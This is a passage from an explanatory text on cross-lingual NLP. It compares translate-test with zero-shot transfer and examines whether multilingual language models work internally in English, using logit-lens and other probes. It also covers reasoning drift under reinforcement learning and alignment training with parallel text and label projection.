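Despite these losses, translation into English often improves accuracy, because English models are better than multilingual ones. *Revisiting Machine Translation for Cross-lingual Classification* (Artetxe, Goswami and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches on six tasks, using NLLB for the translations. RoBERTa is an English encoder similar in design to XLM-R, and DeBERTa is a stronger one. Both translate-test columns include the paper's improvements to the basic method. The scores are accuracies in per cent.

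| Task | XLM-R, zero-shot | RoBERTa, translate-test | DeBERTa, translate-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (XNLI) | 80.1 | 85.9 | 86.7 |
| Paraphrases | 87.1 | 89.3 | 90.3 |
| Star ratings of reviews | 60.6 | 59.1 | 59.2 |
| Causes and effects | 69.1 | 75.7 | 81.3 |
| Story endings | 84.6 | 91.2 | 93.8 |
| School exams | 36.0 | 36.4 | 46.0 |

Translate-test has its largest advantage on tasks that require knowledge or common sense, where a stronger English model helps. It is at a slight disadvantage on reviews, where translation errors outweigh the small benefit of a better model.

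Some of these tests favour translation. XNLI's examples were written and labelled in English before being translated, so translate-test returns the text to its original language, and the labels cannot depend on a distinction that English lacks. The reviews are a better test of this kind of loss because customers wrote them in their own languages, although star ratings seldom depend on whether someone wrote *tú* or *usted*.

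Generative models benefit too. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and Llama 2 on six benchmarks, most of them translated from English, in *Is Translation All You Need?* The table shows the models' average scores out of 100 when they reasoned step by step, for languages with more web text and languages with less.

| Method | ChatGPT, more text | ChatGPT, less text | Llama 2, more text | Llama 2, less text |
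|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and reasoning in the original language | 53.8 | 41.8 | 41.5 | 28.8 |
| Original question, reasoning in English | 59.6 | 49.6 | 51.3 | 36.5 |
| Question translated by Google | 61.4 | 59.0 | 56.4 | 54.4 |
| Question translated by NLLB | 57.3 | 54.2 | 50.7 | 48.3 |

Google's translations into English helped ChatGPT most in languages with less text, where they raised its score on school mathematics from 27% to 73%. NLLB's translations helped less, and in languages with more text ChatGPT did better when it was given the original question and reasoned in English.

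Translation can also make a model behave more consistently across languages, though not necessarily more correctly. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) took a translation tool away from four AI agents, and their actions in different languages became less alike, especially for the agents that had used the tool most.

A system translating between two languages other than English can combine direct translation with translation through English. *A Single Model Ensemble Framework for Neural Machine Translation using Pivot Translation* (2025) describes a system that uses pivot translations as additional candidates. It consistently beat strong alternatives for distant pairs such as Portuguese and Russian.

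### How translated text differs in style

A translation can preserve the meaning of a text and still be harder to classify, because its style differs from that of the text the classifier was trained on. Linguists call the style of translated text *translationese*. It includes unusual word choices and phrasing carried over from the source language.

Artetxe and colleagues devised a way to separate this effect from lost information. They translated English training and test data into another language and back. Let *O* be the original text and *R* the text after this round trip, and let acc(*A*, *B*) be the accuracy of a model that trains on *A* and takes the test in *B*. Then:

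loss from missing information = [acc(*O*, *O*) − acc(*R*, *R*)] / 2

loss from the change of style = [acc(*R*, *R*) − acc(*O*, *R*)] / 2

Suppose a model scores 90% when trained and tested on original text, 84% when trained and tested on round-trip translations, and 80% when trained on original text but tested on round-trip translations. If the two translations in a round trip do equal damage, missing information lowers the score by (90 − 84)/2 = 3 points per translation, and the change of style lowers it by (84 − 80)/2 = 2.

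Missing information usually caused more of the loss than changes in style, which mattered most on XNLI. Adding round-trip text to the training data, so that its style matched the translated test, raised RoBERTa's XNLI score from 79.9% to 85.2%. The same change added only 1.2 points on reviews, so the benefit for ordinary text is smaller than the XNLI result suggests. Because the method starts from English, it cannot detect the loss of distinctions that English lacks, such as the one between *tú* and *usted*.

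Translationese varies with the source language. *Translation Deserves Better* (2024) trained models to answer questions about pictures, using English questions that had been translated into another language and back. The models usually did better on test questions translated into English from that same language. A developer who adapts a classifier to translated text should therefore use the same translation program and languages in training as in deployment.

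Translating the answer back adds more translationese, which readers may notice. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), four of five readers correctly identified a machine translation into a language other than English, although readers had found machine translations into English hard to detect. Idioms and puns received the lowest marks when native speakers judged translated marketing emails in 2026, according to Slator's *Cultural Localization Remains a Weak Spot for AI Translation, Appen Says*.

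### Questions that depend on local culture

Translation helps less consistently with everyday questions. Liu and colleagues collected requests from ChatGPT users in ten languages and had GPT-4o judge the answers. In Japanese, Chinese and Spanish, ChatGPT did better with the original request than with an English translation, while results were mixed for languages with less text. Llama 2 did better with the translation in every language, evidently because it understood other languages so poorly. Answers to the translated requests also had to be translated back into the user's language, which may have lowered their scores.

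Translating exam questions about language and social science into English lowered the Chinese scores of Qwen1.5 and Yi, two models that are strong in Chinese, but raised their scores in some other languages. Translation is therefore most useful when a model is much better at English than at the language of the question.

Translation can also hide which culture a question is about. *CulturALL* (Lin, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,610 difficult questions about everyday situations in 51 countries and regions. Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search scored highest, at 44.5%.

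The questions are in the local language and leave out explicit hints about the culture, as people often do in real life, so a model has to infer it from other clues, including the language itself. A question in Chinese about which flowers to give at a festival in late August points to China, but in English it could refer to many places. Even an accurate translation can remove this clue, because no individual word contained it. Naming the country in the English version might restore it.

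English can work better than the original language, even for cultural questions. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) tested 26 models on questions about the Middle East and North Africa. Switching from English to Arabic, Persian or Turkish made almost all of them less accurate, including those designed for Arabic. The paper leaves open whether the cause is weaker cultural understanding in those languages or weaker language skills in general.

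A system can also choose a method for each question. *No One Fits All* (2026) trained a program to do this and found that the best choice depends on translation quality, how much text exists in the language, and features of the model's responses.

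## Do multilingual language models work in English internally?

A translate-test system produces English text that people can read. A language model might similarly convert a French question into English-like vectors in its middle layers, then convert the result back into French at the end, without writing any English. English would then be a pivot in every answer.

The evidence supports a weaker version of the claim that multilingual models work in English internally. In models trained mostly on English, the vectors in the middle layers are often closer to English words than to words in other languages, but they also hold information that the English words lack. The amount of English that researchers find depends heavily on their method.

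### Reading a middle layer

A generative model passes the vector for each position in a text through a series of layers, each of which adds something to it. After the last layer, a component called the output head compares the vector with a stored vector for every token (a word or word piece) in the vocabulary. The result is a probability for each possible next token. Since the vectors have the same length in every layer, a researcher can also apply the output head to a middle layer. This method is called the *logit lens*, and it has four steps:

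1. Give the model a prompt and take the vector *h* at the last position after a middle layer.
2. Compute a score for each token *t* from its stored vector *u*ₜ: *z*ₜ = *u*ₜ·*h*.
3. Turn the scores into probabilities: *P*(*t*) = e^*z*ₜ / Σₛ e^*z*ₛ, where the sum covers all tokens *s*.
4. See which language the most probable tokens belong to.

The language that a probe such as this one reads from the middle layers is the model's *latent language*.

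Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the logit lens to Llama 2, whose training text was mostly English and only 0.13% Chinese. One prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by *fleur* ("flower") without one. The correct answer was *huā*. The team chose Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English equivalents, so they could compare the two probabilities directly. This is what they found in the largest model, which has 80 layers:

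| Layers | Most probable next token |
|---|---|
| 1–40 | No clear favourite |
| 41–70 | The English word, such as *flower* |
| 71–80 | The Chinese word, such as *huā* |

The results were similar when the model filled a gap in a Chinese sentence, and when the answers were in French, German or Russian. When it only repeated a Chinese word, the probability of Chinese rose as early as that of English. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the detour through English is smaller when a language's words have their own tokens. All the Chinese words they used were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French words and 13% of the Russian ones.

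The logit lens can give an English word the highest probability in a middle layer even when the vector there favours neither language, so such a result doesn't show that Llama 2 translates *fleur* into *flower* and then into *huā*. In an invented example, each vector has only three numbers, for the concept of a flower, the language, and other information such as the instruction to answer in Chinese. The stored vector is (3, 1, 0) for *flower* and (2, −2, 0) for *huā*. A middle-layer vector of (1, 0, 5) favours neither language, since its second number is zero, but its scores are 3 for *flower* and 2 for *huā*. If these are the only two tokens, the logit lens gives *flower* a probability of 73%. The last layers then change the vector to (1, −1, 0), the scores become 2 and 4, and *huā* gets 88%.

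In the example, English leads in the middle only because *flower* has a larger number for the concept. Wendler and colleagues prefer this kind of explanation, proposing that the middle layers represent concepts, which lie closer to English words because the model has seen so much English. They also found that much of each middle-layer vector points in directions that hardly affect the output head, like the 5 in the example, though later layers can still use this information.

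### Content words and function words

*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) tested longer text by having four models write sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. GPT-4o then judged whether the tokens decoded by the logit lens included a close English equivalent of each word. The Mandarin figures are the clearest because no Mandarin word is spelled like an English one, whereas Dutch *water* could be either language. An English equivalent appeared for 71% of the Mandarin words in Gemma 2, 69% in Mixtral, 55% in Llama 3.1 and 41% in Aya-23. Aya-23 was trained on 23 languages, the most of the four models.

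Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, but prepositions and determiners seldom did in Llama 3.1 and Aya-23. When Llama 3.1 was writing a French sentence about a boat, *eau*, *lac* and *soleil* first appeared as "water", "lake" and "sun", but *du* and *le* did not appear in English first. The division is not strict. In a Dutch example, the pronoun *ze* first appeared as "they", but the conjunction *en* did not appear as "and".

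One likely reason for the difference is that the choice between *le* and *la* depends on the gender of the French noun, which English does little to indicate. The method may also miss function words such as *du* ("of the") that have no exact one-word equivalent in English. If most function words do not pass through an internal English stage, that stage is a poor explanation for errors on them.

Schut and colleagues also computed a direction for a topic and added it to the model's vectors while it wrote, much as Nguyen and colleagues did for negation. Directions computed from English text were the most effective, even when the model was writing in another language. The researchers argue that if the models used a language-neutral space, directions from every language would work equally well.

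Another possible explanation is that English text gives a more accurate estimate of a direction that all the languages share, because the models are best at English. The directions from different languages were similar, with cosines of about 0.8. When the team blended a model's vectors for "capital of Canada" and its Dutch translation, the model could still name the city. The proportions of the blend affected which language it answered in, although the models answered in English most often. This suggests that the models store the fact and the language partly separately.

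### Three probes of the same vectors

If different methods detect different languages in the same vector, no single method can settle whether the models work in English internally. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) compared three probes on up to 12 models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and up to 27 languages.

One was the ordinary logit lens. Another was the *tuned lens*, which adds a step trained to convert each layer's vectors into those of the final layer before applying the output head. The last was a geometric probe that does not use the output head. At each layer, it models the vectors from each language's texts as a cloud of points, then calculates how likely a new vector is to belong to each cloud:

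*q*(language) = π × *p*(*h*) for that language's cloud / sum of π × *p*(*h*) over all the clouds

Here *p*(*h*) is the density of the cloud at *h*, and π is the cloud's weight. The table shows what the probes would output for the made-up vector (1, 0, 5) and what Bayazit and colleagues found in the later layers when they gave models exam questions in languages other than English.

| Probe | Reading of (1, 0, 5) | Result on exam questions |
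|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | English, 73% | Much more English than the other probes |
| Tuned lens | Chinese, 88%, if it learns to convert the vector to (1, −1, 0) | Mainly the language of the question |
| Geometric probe | Chinese, if Chinese texts usually have a third number near 5 and English texts do not | More of the question's language and less English than the logit lens |

The geometric probe also showed languages beginning to mix in earlier layers than the logit lens suggests. All three readings can be correct, because they measure different properties of the same vector.

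In translations between languages other than English, English competed strongly with the correct language in Llama 2, less in Aya-23 and least in Apertus, the most multilingual of the three. The logit lens and the geometric probe gave more similar results for Apertus, where both detected little English. But the geometric probe also detected a temporary rise in English in some layers of Aya-23, so the English bias does not come purely from the output head.

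Bayazit and colleagues expected instruction training to increase the English bias, because its data are often less multilingual than pre-training data, but they found little systematic change. The bias seems to come mainly from pre-training, at least in the models they tested.

Each probe has a weakness. The logit lens applies the output head to vectors it was not trained on. The tuned lens learns to predict the final answer, so it may miss a real English stage, which is why Wendler and colleagues did not use it. The geometric probe may respond to something that varies with language, such as the script, although its results were similar across exam subjects.

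The probes also can't be checked against a known correct answer, because no one can observe a latent language directly. A probe can show that English is readable from a vector, but not that later layers use that information. To show that they do, researchers have to change the vector and see whether the output changes, which Bayazit and colleagues did not do.

### Does the default have to be English?

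If the bias comes from pre-training, a model trained mostly on another language should default to that language. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng et al., 2024) tested this by applying the logit lens to 166 words in three 13-billion-parameter models. The table shows the make-up of each model's training text and the logit lens results when the models worked in Japanese.

| Model | Training text | Latent language |
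|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 90% English, 0.1% Japanese | English |
| Swallow | Llama 2, trained further on 90% Japanese and 10% English | English and Japanese |
| LLM-jp | 50% English, 50% Japanese | Mainly Japanese |

The language LLM-jp defaulted to in its middle layers also depended on the language of the answer. Japanese was more probable than English when the answer was in Chinese, but English was more probable when it was in French. The Chinese result may be partly due to shared characters. The test used word pairs that are written differently in Japanese and Chinese, but in the paper's own example, the word for "principle", the first of the two characters is the same.

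Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025), in *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, found that a Chinese-adapted version of Llama 2 also defaults to its added language, with Chinese dominating most layers even when the model was translating from English. On the same task, Aya-23 activated several languages. English was still the strongest, but the others included Japanese, which was neither the source nor the target language.

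In *LinguaMap*, Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026) found an English bias in the middle layers of Qwen 3, a Chinese model with 32 billion parameters, but none in the older multilingual model Bloom. Bloom solved fewer than 1% of the school mathematics problems, compared with 67% for Qwen. Avoiding an English bias is therefore not enough to make a model good at other languages. The comparison does not show that the bias helps, because the models also differ in size and age.

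A shared internal representation does not require a dominant language. When Harrasse and colleagues retrained small models on data with different proportions of English, the models developed features that respond to several languages even when no language dominated. Changing a small set of features in the last layers was enough to switch the output language. Tamo and colleagues likewise corrected Qwen's tendency to answer in the wrong language by retraining only its last layers, which contain 3% to 5% of its parameters.

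Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, uses some of the same internal features for English, French and Chinese, according to Anthropic's research summary, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*. Each feature responds to a pattern such as a word or an idea. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Anthropic built a more interpretable copy of part of the model from 30 million features, used it to trace how one feature activates another, and checked the results by changing features in the original model. When asked for the opposite of "small" in several languages, Claude first activates a shared concept and then produces the word in the right language, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's "AI microscope" reveals how Claude plans ahead when generating poetry*.

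Shared features and an English bias can coexist, since a model may use the same representation of a concept for every language, and that representation may still lie closest to the English word. Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gives them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published examples are cases where it worked.

### Reasoning that drifts into English

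Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this visible text can also switch to English. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) studied reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each problem several times and is rewarded for correct answers. The researchers translated school mathematics problems into five languages and trained small models on one language at a time. The table shows the percentage of test problems answered correctly and the percentage of words in the model's reasoning that were in the language of the problem.

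| Model and language | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words in that language before | Words in that language after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, Ukrainian | 53.8 | 70.9 | 82.9 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2, Thai | 58.3 | 74.6 | 94.2 | 84.1 |
| Llama 3.2, Japanese | 56.0 | 62.6 | 97.0 | 96.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, Thai | 36.6 | 68.3 | 87.2 | 8.3 |
| Qwen 2.5, Ukrainian | 34.8 | 39.7 | 98.8 | 99.3 |
| OLMo 2, Korean | 6.6 | 46.5 | 93.7 | 14.3 |

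The drift happens even though the reward takes no account of language. The training method compares each attempt with the others on the same problem. If *r* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, an attempt's advantage is:

*A* = (*r* − average *r*) / standard deviation of *r*

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model makes six attempts in Ukrainian, two of them correct, and two in English, both correct. If a correct attempt scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1 and each wrong one −1. The advantages add up to −2 for Ukrainian and +2 for English, so the model becomes more likely to use English in later attempts.

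Training on harder problems increases the language drift. After training on Korean school problems, Qwen still wrote 94% of its reasoning in Korean. With harder problems added to the training data, the share fell to 14.5%, while accuracy rose from 43.1% to 47.5%. An extra reward for staying in the right language almost entirely prevented the drift in Llama's Ukrainian reasoning, but reduced the gain in accuracy.

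A model can make large gains without drifting much. Llama improved about as much in Thai as in Ukrainian, while still writing most of its reasoning in Thai. These models have only 1 to 3 billion parameters, but the researchers report that the trade-off persists in larger ones.

A model may also write its reasoning in a language other than its latent language. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, made models reason in the language of each problem, then cut the reasoning short and asked for the answer. On school problems in languages such as English, French and Chinese, the largest model was right about 20% of the time with no written reasoning. The logit lens showed the correct answer emerging across the layers in much the same way in every language, along a path close to the English one. So requiring a model to write in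 Ukrainian does not guarantee that its internal computation is less English.

### What would an English bias do to idioms and local meanings?

Models keep some distinctions that a translation into English loses, so their middle layers must contain more than ordinary English words. GPT-3.5, for example, could tell a *Cousin* (male) from a *Cousine* (female) when it answered questions in German, although English calls both "cousin". We would expect this if the middle layers represented meaning in a concept space.

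An English bias could still do harm without erasing anything. It might pull an Italian exclamation such as *porca puttana* towards the literal English insult rather than "bloody hell", or favour the literal English wording of a Chinese idiom. But the literal errors described earlier do not show that this happens, because a model with no English bias would make the same errors if it combined the meanings of the Chinese words one by one.

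In one example involving culture, Zhong and colleagues asked in Japanese which month the school year starts in Japan. The correct answer is April. Llama 2's middle layers favoured September, when American schools start, and April appeared only in the later layers. September appeared in one layer of Swallow and not at all in LLM-jp. This result is suggestive, but it comes from a single question, and Llama 2's later layers corrected the answer. Schools in many other countries also start in September, so the first guess may reflect what is most common in the training text rather than anything specific to English.

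Causal experiments have mostly tested other abilities, such as reasoning. In *Unlocking Multilingual Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs and LVLMs via Representation Engineering*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2025) shifted models' middle-layer vectors towards those for English, then the later ones back towards the language of the question. This improved reasoning in other languages by an average of 5.5%, and by 7.5% in Thai and Swahili. Making the middle layers' vectors more like those for English can therefore help with mathematics. The improvement also implies that the models were not already processing these questions just as they process English ones.

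The closest test for culture is in *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment*, where shifting vectors towards the local setting improved answers to culturally specific questions. This shows that models can make better use of local knowledge, but not that an English stage caused their original mistakes. Researchers could test that by removing the English-leaning part of the middle-layer vectors while a model interprets idioms or local expressions, and checking whether it makes fewer literal errors. They would also need to remove an unrelated part of the same size for comparison, because in Dankers and colleagues' experiment a similar control disrupted idioms almost as much as the main test did.

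## Can parallel text and machine translation close the gap for low-resource languages?

Parallel text and machine translation can close part of the gap, and they help most in languages that barely appear in a model's training data. Developers can use parallel text to retrain an encoder so that matching words get more similar vectors. They can also machine-translate the labelled data or the user's input. Both methods depend on usable translations, which are scarcest for the languages that most need help.

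### Pulling matching words together

Cao and colleagues, whose training removed the difference between function words and content words in mBERT, used this procedure:

1. Collect sentences in other languages together with their English translations.
2. Run a word-alignment program in both directions and keep only the one-to-one links that both runs produce.
3. Discard links between identical strings, such as numbers, because mBERT already aligns these.
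4. Train the encoder to bring the vectors of linked words together, while keeping the English vectors close to their original values.
5. Fine-tune the encoder on English labels as usual.

For step 4, let *f*₀ be the original encoder and *f* the one in training. Let *x* be a foreign word in its sentence and *y* the English word linked to it. The training minimises:

Σ ‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*)‖² + λ Σ ‖*f*(*y*) − *f*₀(*y*)‖²

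The first sum covers all the links, and the second covers all the English words, linked or not. Without the second sum, the encoder could reduce the total to zero by giving every word the same vector. Cao and colleagues set λ to 1, so both sums have the same weight.

They used the parliamentary proceedings described earlier and trained on all five languages at once. The table gives XNLI accuracy, in per cent, for different numbers of sentence pairs per language.

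| Sentence pairs | English | Spanish | French | German | Bulgarian | Greek | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4 | 74.5 | 73.4 | 70.4 | 68.7 | 67.0 | 72.4 |
| 10,000 | 79.2 | 75.3 | 74.1 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 67.5 | 73.2 |
| 50,000 | 81.1 | 75.0 | 74.5 | 72.6 | 73.0 | 69.6 | 74.3 |
| 250,000 | 80.1 | 75.5 | 74.5 | 73.1 | 73.4 | 71.4 | 74.7 |

The average includes English, which hides some of the improvement. Without English, it rises from 70.8% to 71.9% with 10,000 pairs and 73.6% with 250,000. Greek, the weakest language, gains only half a point from the first 10,000 pairs but 4.4 points from 250,000, which brings it level with translate-train. Bulgarian, which also uses a non-Latin script, gains 2.3 points from the first 10,000, so script alone cannot explain Greek's small initial gain.

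Alignment training nearly closed the gap between Greek and Spanish in matching words in context. Cao and colleagues found the right match for 13.9% of Greek words and 32.5% of Spanish words before the training, and for 49.8% and 51.0% afterwards. Greek accuracy on XNLI was still 4.1 points below Spanish, so much of that difference must have a cause other than word alignment.

Greek has plenty of text compared with most languages. Urdu is a harder case, and its parallel sentences came from translations of the Quran, which has little in common with the XNLI questions. Alignment on 20,000 pairs raised Urdu accuracy from 60.3% to 61.1%. Even translate-train reached only 61.6%, so alignment had little room to help.

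### Do the gains hold up?

Cao and colleagues reported one task and one training run. Results vary between runs because the classifier's starting weights and the order of the examples are random. In *Do Explicit Alignments Robustly Improve Multilingual Encoders?*, Wu and Dredze (2020) therefore used four tasks, averaged five runs and trained on up to a million sentence pairs per language.

They also tried a *contrastive* loss, which requires a word to be closer to its match than to other words, instead of just close to it. If *s* measures similarity and *T* is a constant, here 0.1, the loss for a linked pair is:

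loss = −log [e^(*s*(*x*, *y*)/*T*) / Σₕ e^(*s*(*x*, *h*)/*T*)]

The sum covers the correct match *y* and the other words *h* in the same batch. The fraction works like the probability of choosing the correct match. If *x* has a similarity of 0.8 to *y* and 0.6 to each of two other words, the fraction is e⁸/(e⁸ + 2e⁶), or 79%. If all the vectors were the same, the fraction would be only 33%, so the encoder can't minimize this loss by making every word alike.

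The table shows average scores over English and eight other languages. The first two tasks are inference and finding names.

| Model | XNLI | Names | Part-of-speech tagging | Parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 70.1 | 67.7 | 78.3 | 52.6 |
| mBERT, squared distance | 70.3 | 67.8 | 78.2 | 52.8 |
| mBERT, contrastive | 70.4 | 67.2 | 79.0 | 53.3 |
| XLM-R base | 76.4 | 66.4 | 81.2 | 57.3 |
| XLM-R base, squared distance | 75.8 | 65.5 | 81.4 | 55.9 |
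| XLM-R base, contrastive | 76.1 | 66.2 | 81.5 | 57.4 |
| XLM-R large | 80.4 | 71.0 | 82.6 | 59.4 |

Reducing the squared distance between linked words made no reliable difference to mBERT and slightly harmed XLM-R on three tasks. The contrastive loss slightly improved mBERT's tagging and parsing. Using a larger model helped much more than either method, and Wu and Dredze conclude that adding text and parameters may be a better use of resources.

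Unlike the earlier experiment, theirs penalised changes in the model's parameters instead of changes in the English vectors, and combined the two sets of word links by a different rule. It also left out Bulgarian and Greek, the two languages that had gained most in the earlier one. Their results are therefore strong evidence against a general benefit, but weaker evidence against the gains in those two languages.

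Later experiments suggest that both results can be right, because the effect depends on the model and the task. In *AlignFreeze*, Bakos, Gaschi and colleagues (2025) counted only changes larger than one standard deviation between runs. On inference, alignment training improved mBERT in 8 of 12 languages and worsened it in none, but it worsened XLM-R in 8 and improved it in none. On question answering, it worsened mBERT in all 11 languages and XLM-R in 10.

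Small models gain the most from alignment training. In *Exploring the Relationship between Alignment and Cross-lingual Transfer in Multilingual Transformers*, Gaschi, Cerda and colleagues (2023) tested a compressed version of mBERT with 66 million parameters. Trained on English labels, it tagged 51.0% of Arabic words correctly. Alignment training during fine-tuning raised this to 66.8%, slightly above the 65.1% of XLM-R large, which has five times as many parameters. They also found that fine-tuning on tagging sharply reduced alignment in small models, whereas fine-tuning on inference increased it, especially in large models. This may be why alignment training helps more with tagging than with inference.

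Bakos and colleagues suspected that the training also overwrites useful information. When they kept the lower half of XLM-R's layers fixed, tagging improved in 18 of 34 languages instead of 11 and worsened in none. Inference still got worse in six languages.

### Languages the model has never seen

Most of these tests used languages with plenty of text. In *Rethinking what Matters*, Nguyen, Anugraha and colleagues (2025) aligned mBERT and XLM-R on 65 languages, 29 of them low-resource. Their best settings raised scores by up to 10 points in low-resource languages absent from pre-training, but slightly lowered them in better-resourced languages.

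Word-alignment programs are often unreliable for low-resource languages, so Nguyen and colleagues instead averaged the vectors of all the words in a sentence and trained the encoder to match this average to the translation's average. This took about 20 minutes instead of almost two hours, but it was less accurate in five of six comparisons. On tagging, XLM-R scored 69.1% with sentence averages and 71.3% with word alignments, so imperfect alignments can still carry useful information.

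Parallel text in other languages can help when the target language has none. Alignment training on such text improved accuracy on AmericasNLI, a set of inference questions in ten indigenous languages of the Americas, even though none of the ten was in the pre-training or alignment data. Training on a smaller set of languages with very different grammar and sounds worked better than using all 65.

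The choice of languages matters when there is money for only a few. XLM-R averaged 58.6 across tagging, named-entity recognition and inference without alignment training, and 61.9 after alignment training on all 65 languages. Training on ten randomly chosen low-resource languages raised the score to 61.1, while training on ten high-resource languages raised it to 60.2. For mBERT, the high-resource languages made almost no difference.

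There is little evidence on generative models. In a preliminary experiment with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, Nguyen and colleagues found that alignment training raised accuracy in other languages from 38.8% to 41.9% on tagging and from 56.5% to 57.8% on inference, but lowered the score for finding names from 31.6 to 30.2. They describe the results as inconclusive and warn that a chatbot might answer in the wrong language if its vectors no longer differ by language. Hämmerl and colleagues likewise argue that generative models need a balance between information shared across languages and information specific to each.

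### How translation errors distort the vectors

A simple calculation illustrates why the kind of error matters as well as the number. Suppose that the English vectors are fixed and that the correct match for a foreign word has the vector *y*. A share ε of the word's links are random mistakes, and the English words at the other end of them have the average vector *m*. Training by squared distance looks for the vector *v* that minimises:

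(1 − ε)‖*v* − *y*‖² + ε × average of ‖*v* − *z*‖²

Here *z* stands for the vector of each wrong match. Setting the derivative to zero gives:

*v* = (1 − ε)*y* + ε*m*

Suppose *cat* has the vector (4, 0), *dog* has (0, 4), the average wrong match is (1, 1), and a quarter of the links are wrong. German *Katze* then gets the vector 0.75 × (4, 0) + 0.25 × (1, 1) = (3.25, 0.25), and *Hund* ("dog") gets (0.25, 3.25). The German words are 4.2 apart, compared with 5.7 for the English ones. All words move towards the same point, but each remains closest to its correct match.

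This crowding can change a classifier's decision in borderline cases. With the linear classifier described earlier, the score of *v* is (1 − ε) times the score of *y* plus ε times the score of *m*. If *m* scores −1 and a quarter of the links are wrong (ε = 0.25), a *y* score of 2 gives *v* a score of 1.25, and the label stays the same. A *y* score of 0.2 gives *v* a score of −0.1, which changes the label.

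More text makes random errors less harmful, because the average of many wrong links is much the same for every word. But if a rare word has only four links and one wrongly leads to *dog*, the word moves a quarter of the way towards *dog*.

Systematic translation errors do not average out as more text is added. Suppose a translation program renders *den Löffel abgeben* ("to die") literally as "hand in the spoon" 80% of the time and correctly the other 20%. If the vector for dying is (4, 0) and the vector for handing in a spoon is (0, 4), averaging over the translations gives the German idiom the vector 0.2 × (4, 0) + 0.8 × (0, 4) = (0.8, 3.2), which is much closer to the literal meaning. Another million sentences from the same program would not correct this.

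Real training is less tidy, because an encoder cannot set each vector independently and a contrastive loss does not produce a simple average. Experiments on the quality of the links also disagree. Gaschi and colleagues aligned XLM-R with links from two automatic programs and from a bilingual dictionary, using only unambiguous dictionary matches:

| Source of word links | Part-of-speech tagging | Names |
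|---|---|---|
| No alignment training | 78.8 | 60.4 |
| FastAlign, a statistical program | 78.6 | 61.4 |
| AWESOME-align, a neural program | 78.6 | 62.0 |
| Bilingual dictionary | 79.9 | 63.9 |

The dictionary links worked best, perhaps because they contain fewer errors. Gaschi and colleagues suggest another possible reason, which is that dictionaries supply more content words and fewer function words, so leaving out function words may have helped as much as removing errors. Wu and Dredze, however, found that switching to lower-quality parallel text barely affected their results.

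None of these experiments tests for systematic errors in idioms. A dictionary of single words would not prevent these errors, because it would link *Löffel* to "spoon" even inside the idiom.

### Copying labels onto translated sentences

Translate-train produces training data in the target language, so the vectors don't need to be adjusted. If a label applies to a whole sentence, the developer can attach it to the translation. If it applies to particular words, the program has to find those words in the translation, a step called *label projection*. For example, if "service" is labeled in "The service was excellent", the program follows the word link and puts the label on *servicio* in the Spanish sentence.

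Links can be missing or conflict, so label projection needs rules for repairing them. *Model and Data Transfer for Cross-Lingual Sequence Labelling in Zero-Resource Settings* (García-Ferrero, Agerri and Rigau, 2022) joins two labelled stretches if only one unlabelled word separates them, and otherwise keeps the longest stretch.

They tested the method on finding names in news and on finding the words in restaurant reviews for what the customer is judging, such as "service" or "sushi". The table gives F1 scores for XLM-R large. The last column shows the result of training on target-language text labelled by people.

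| Task and language | Zero-shot | Translate-train | Translate-test | Local labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, Spanish | 79.3 | 73.7 | 64.0 | 83.6 |
| Reviews, French | 74.6 | 66.1 | 60.7 | 82.2 |
| Reviews, Dutch | 77.7 | 74.0 | 72.9 | 80.4 |
| Reviews, Russian | 76.8 | 69.3 | 62.2 | 82.8 |
| Reviews, Turkish | 62.4 | 57.8 | 33.7 | 72.3 |
| Names, Spanish | 79.5 | 70.9 | 74.0 | 88.9 |
| Names, German | 74.5 | 73.7 | 72.9 | 85.1 |
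| Names, Dutch | 82.3 | 77.5 | 77.2 | 92.9 |
| Names, Italian | 76.0 | 73.7 | 73.5 | 87.5 |

Zero-shot transfer scores highest in every row. With the weaker mBERT, the results were mixed, and translate-train raised the Russian review score from 53.8 to 62.9. Translation is therefore more useful when the multilingual model is weak.

García-Ferrero and colleagues tested whether label projection caused the losses by having people copy the review labels onto the translations by hand. This raised the Spanish score only from 73.7 to 75.1 and the French score from 66.1 to 67.9, so most of the loss in these languages must come from the translated text itself.

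Yet the translations were often correct. The trouble is that a program tends to translate a term the same way each time, but Spanish customers use several words for the same thing. The table shows how often each word appears as a labelled target in the training data.

| English | Spanish | Reviews written in Spanish | Reviews translated from English |
|---|---|---|---|
| service | *servicio* | 229 | 133 |
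| service | *trato* | 54 | 0 |
| service | *atención* | 35 | 0 |
| place | *sitio* | 41 | 2 |
| place | *lugar* | 19 | 91 |

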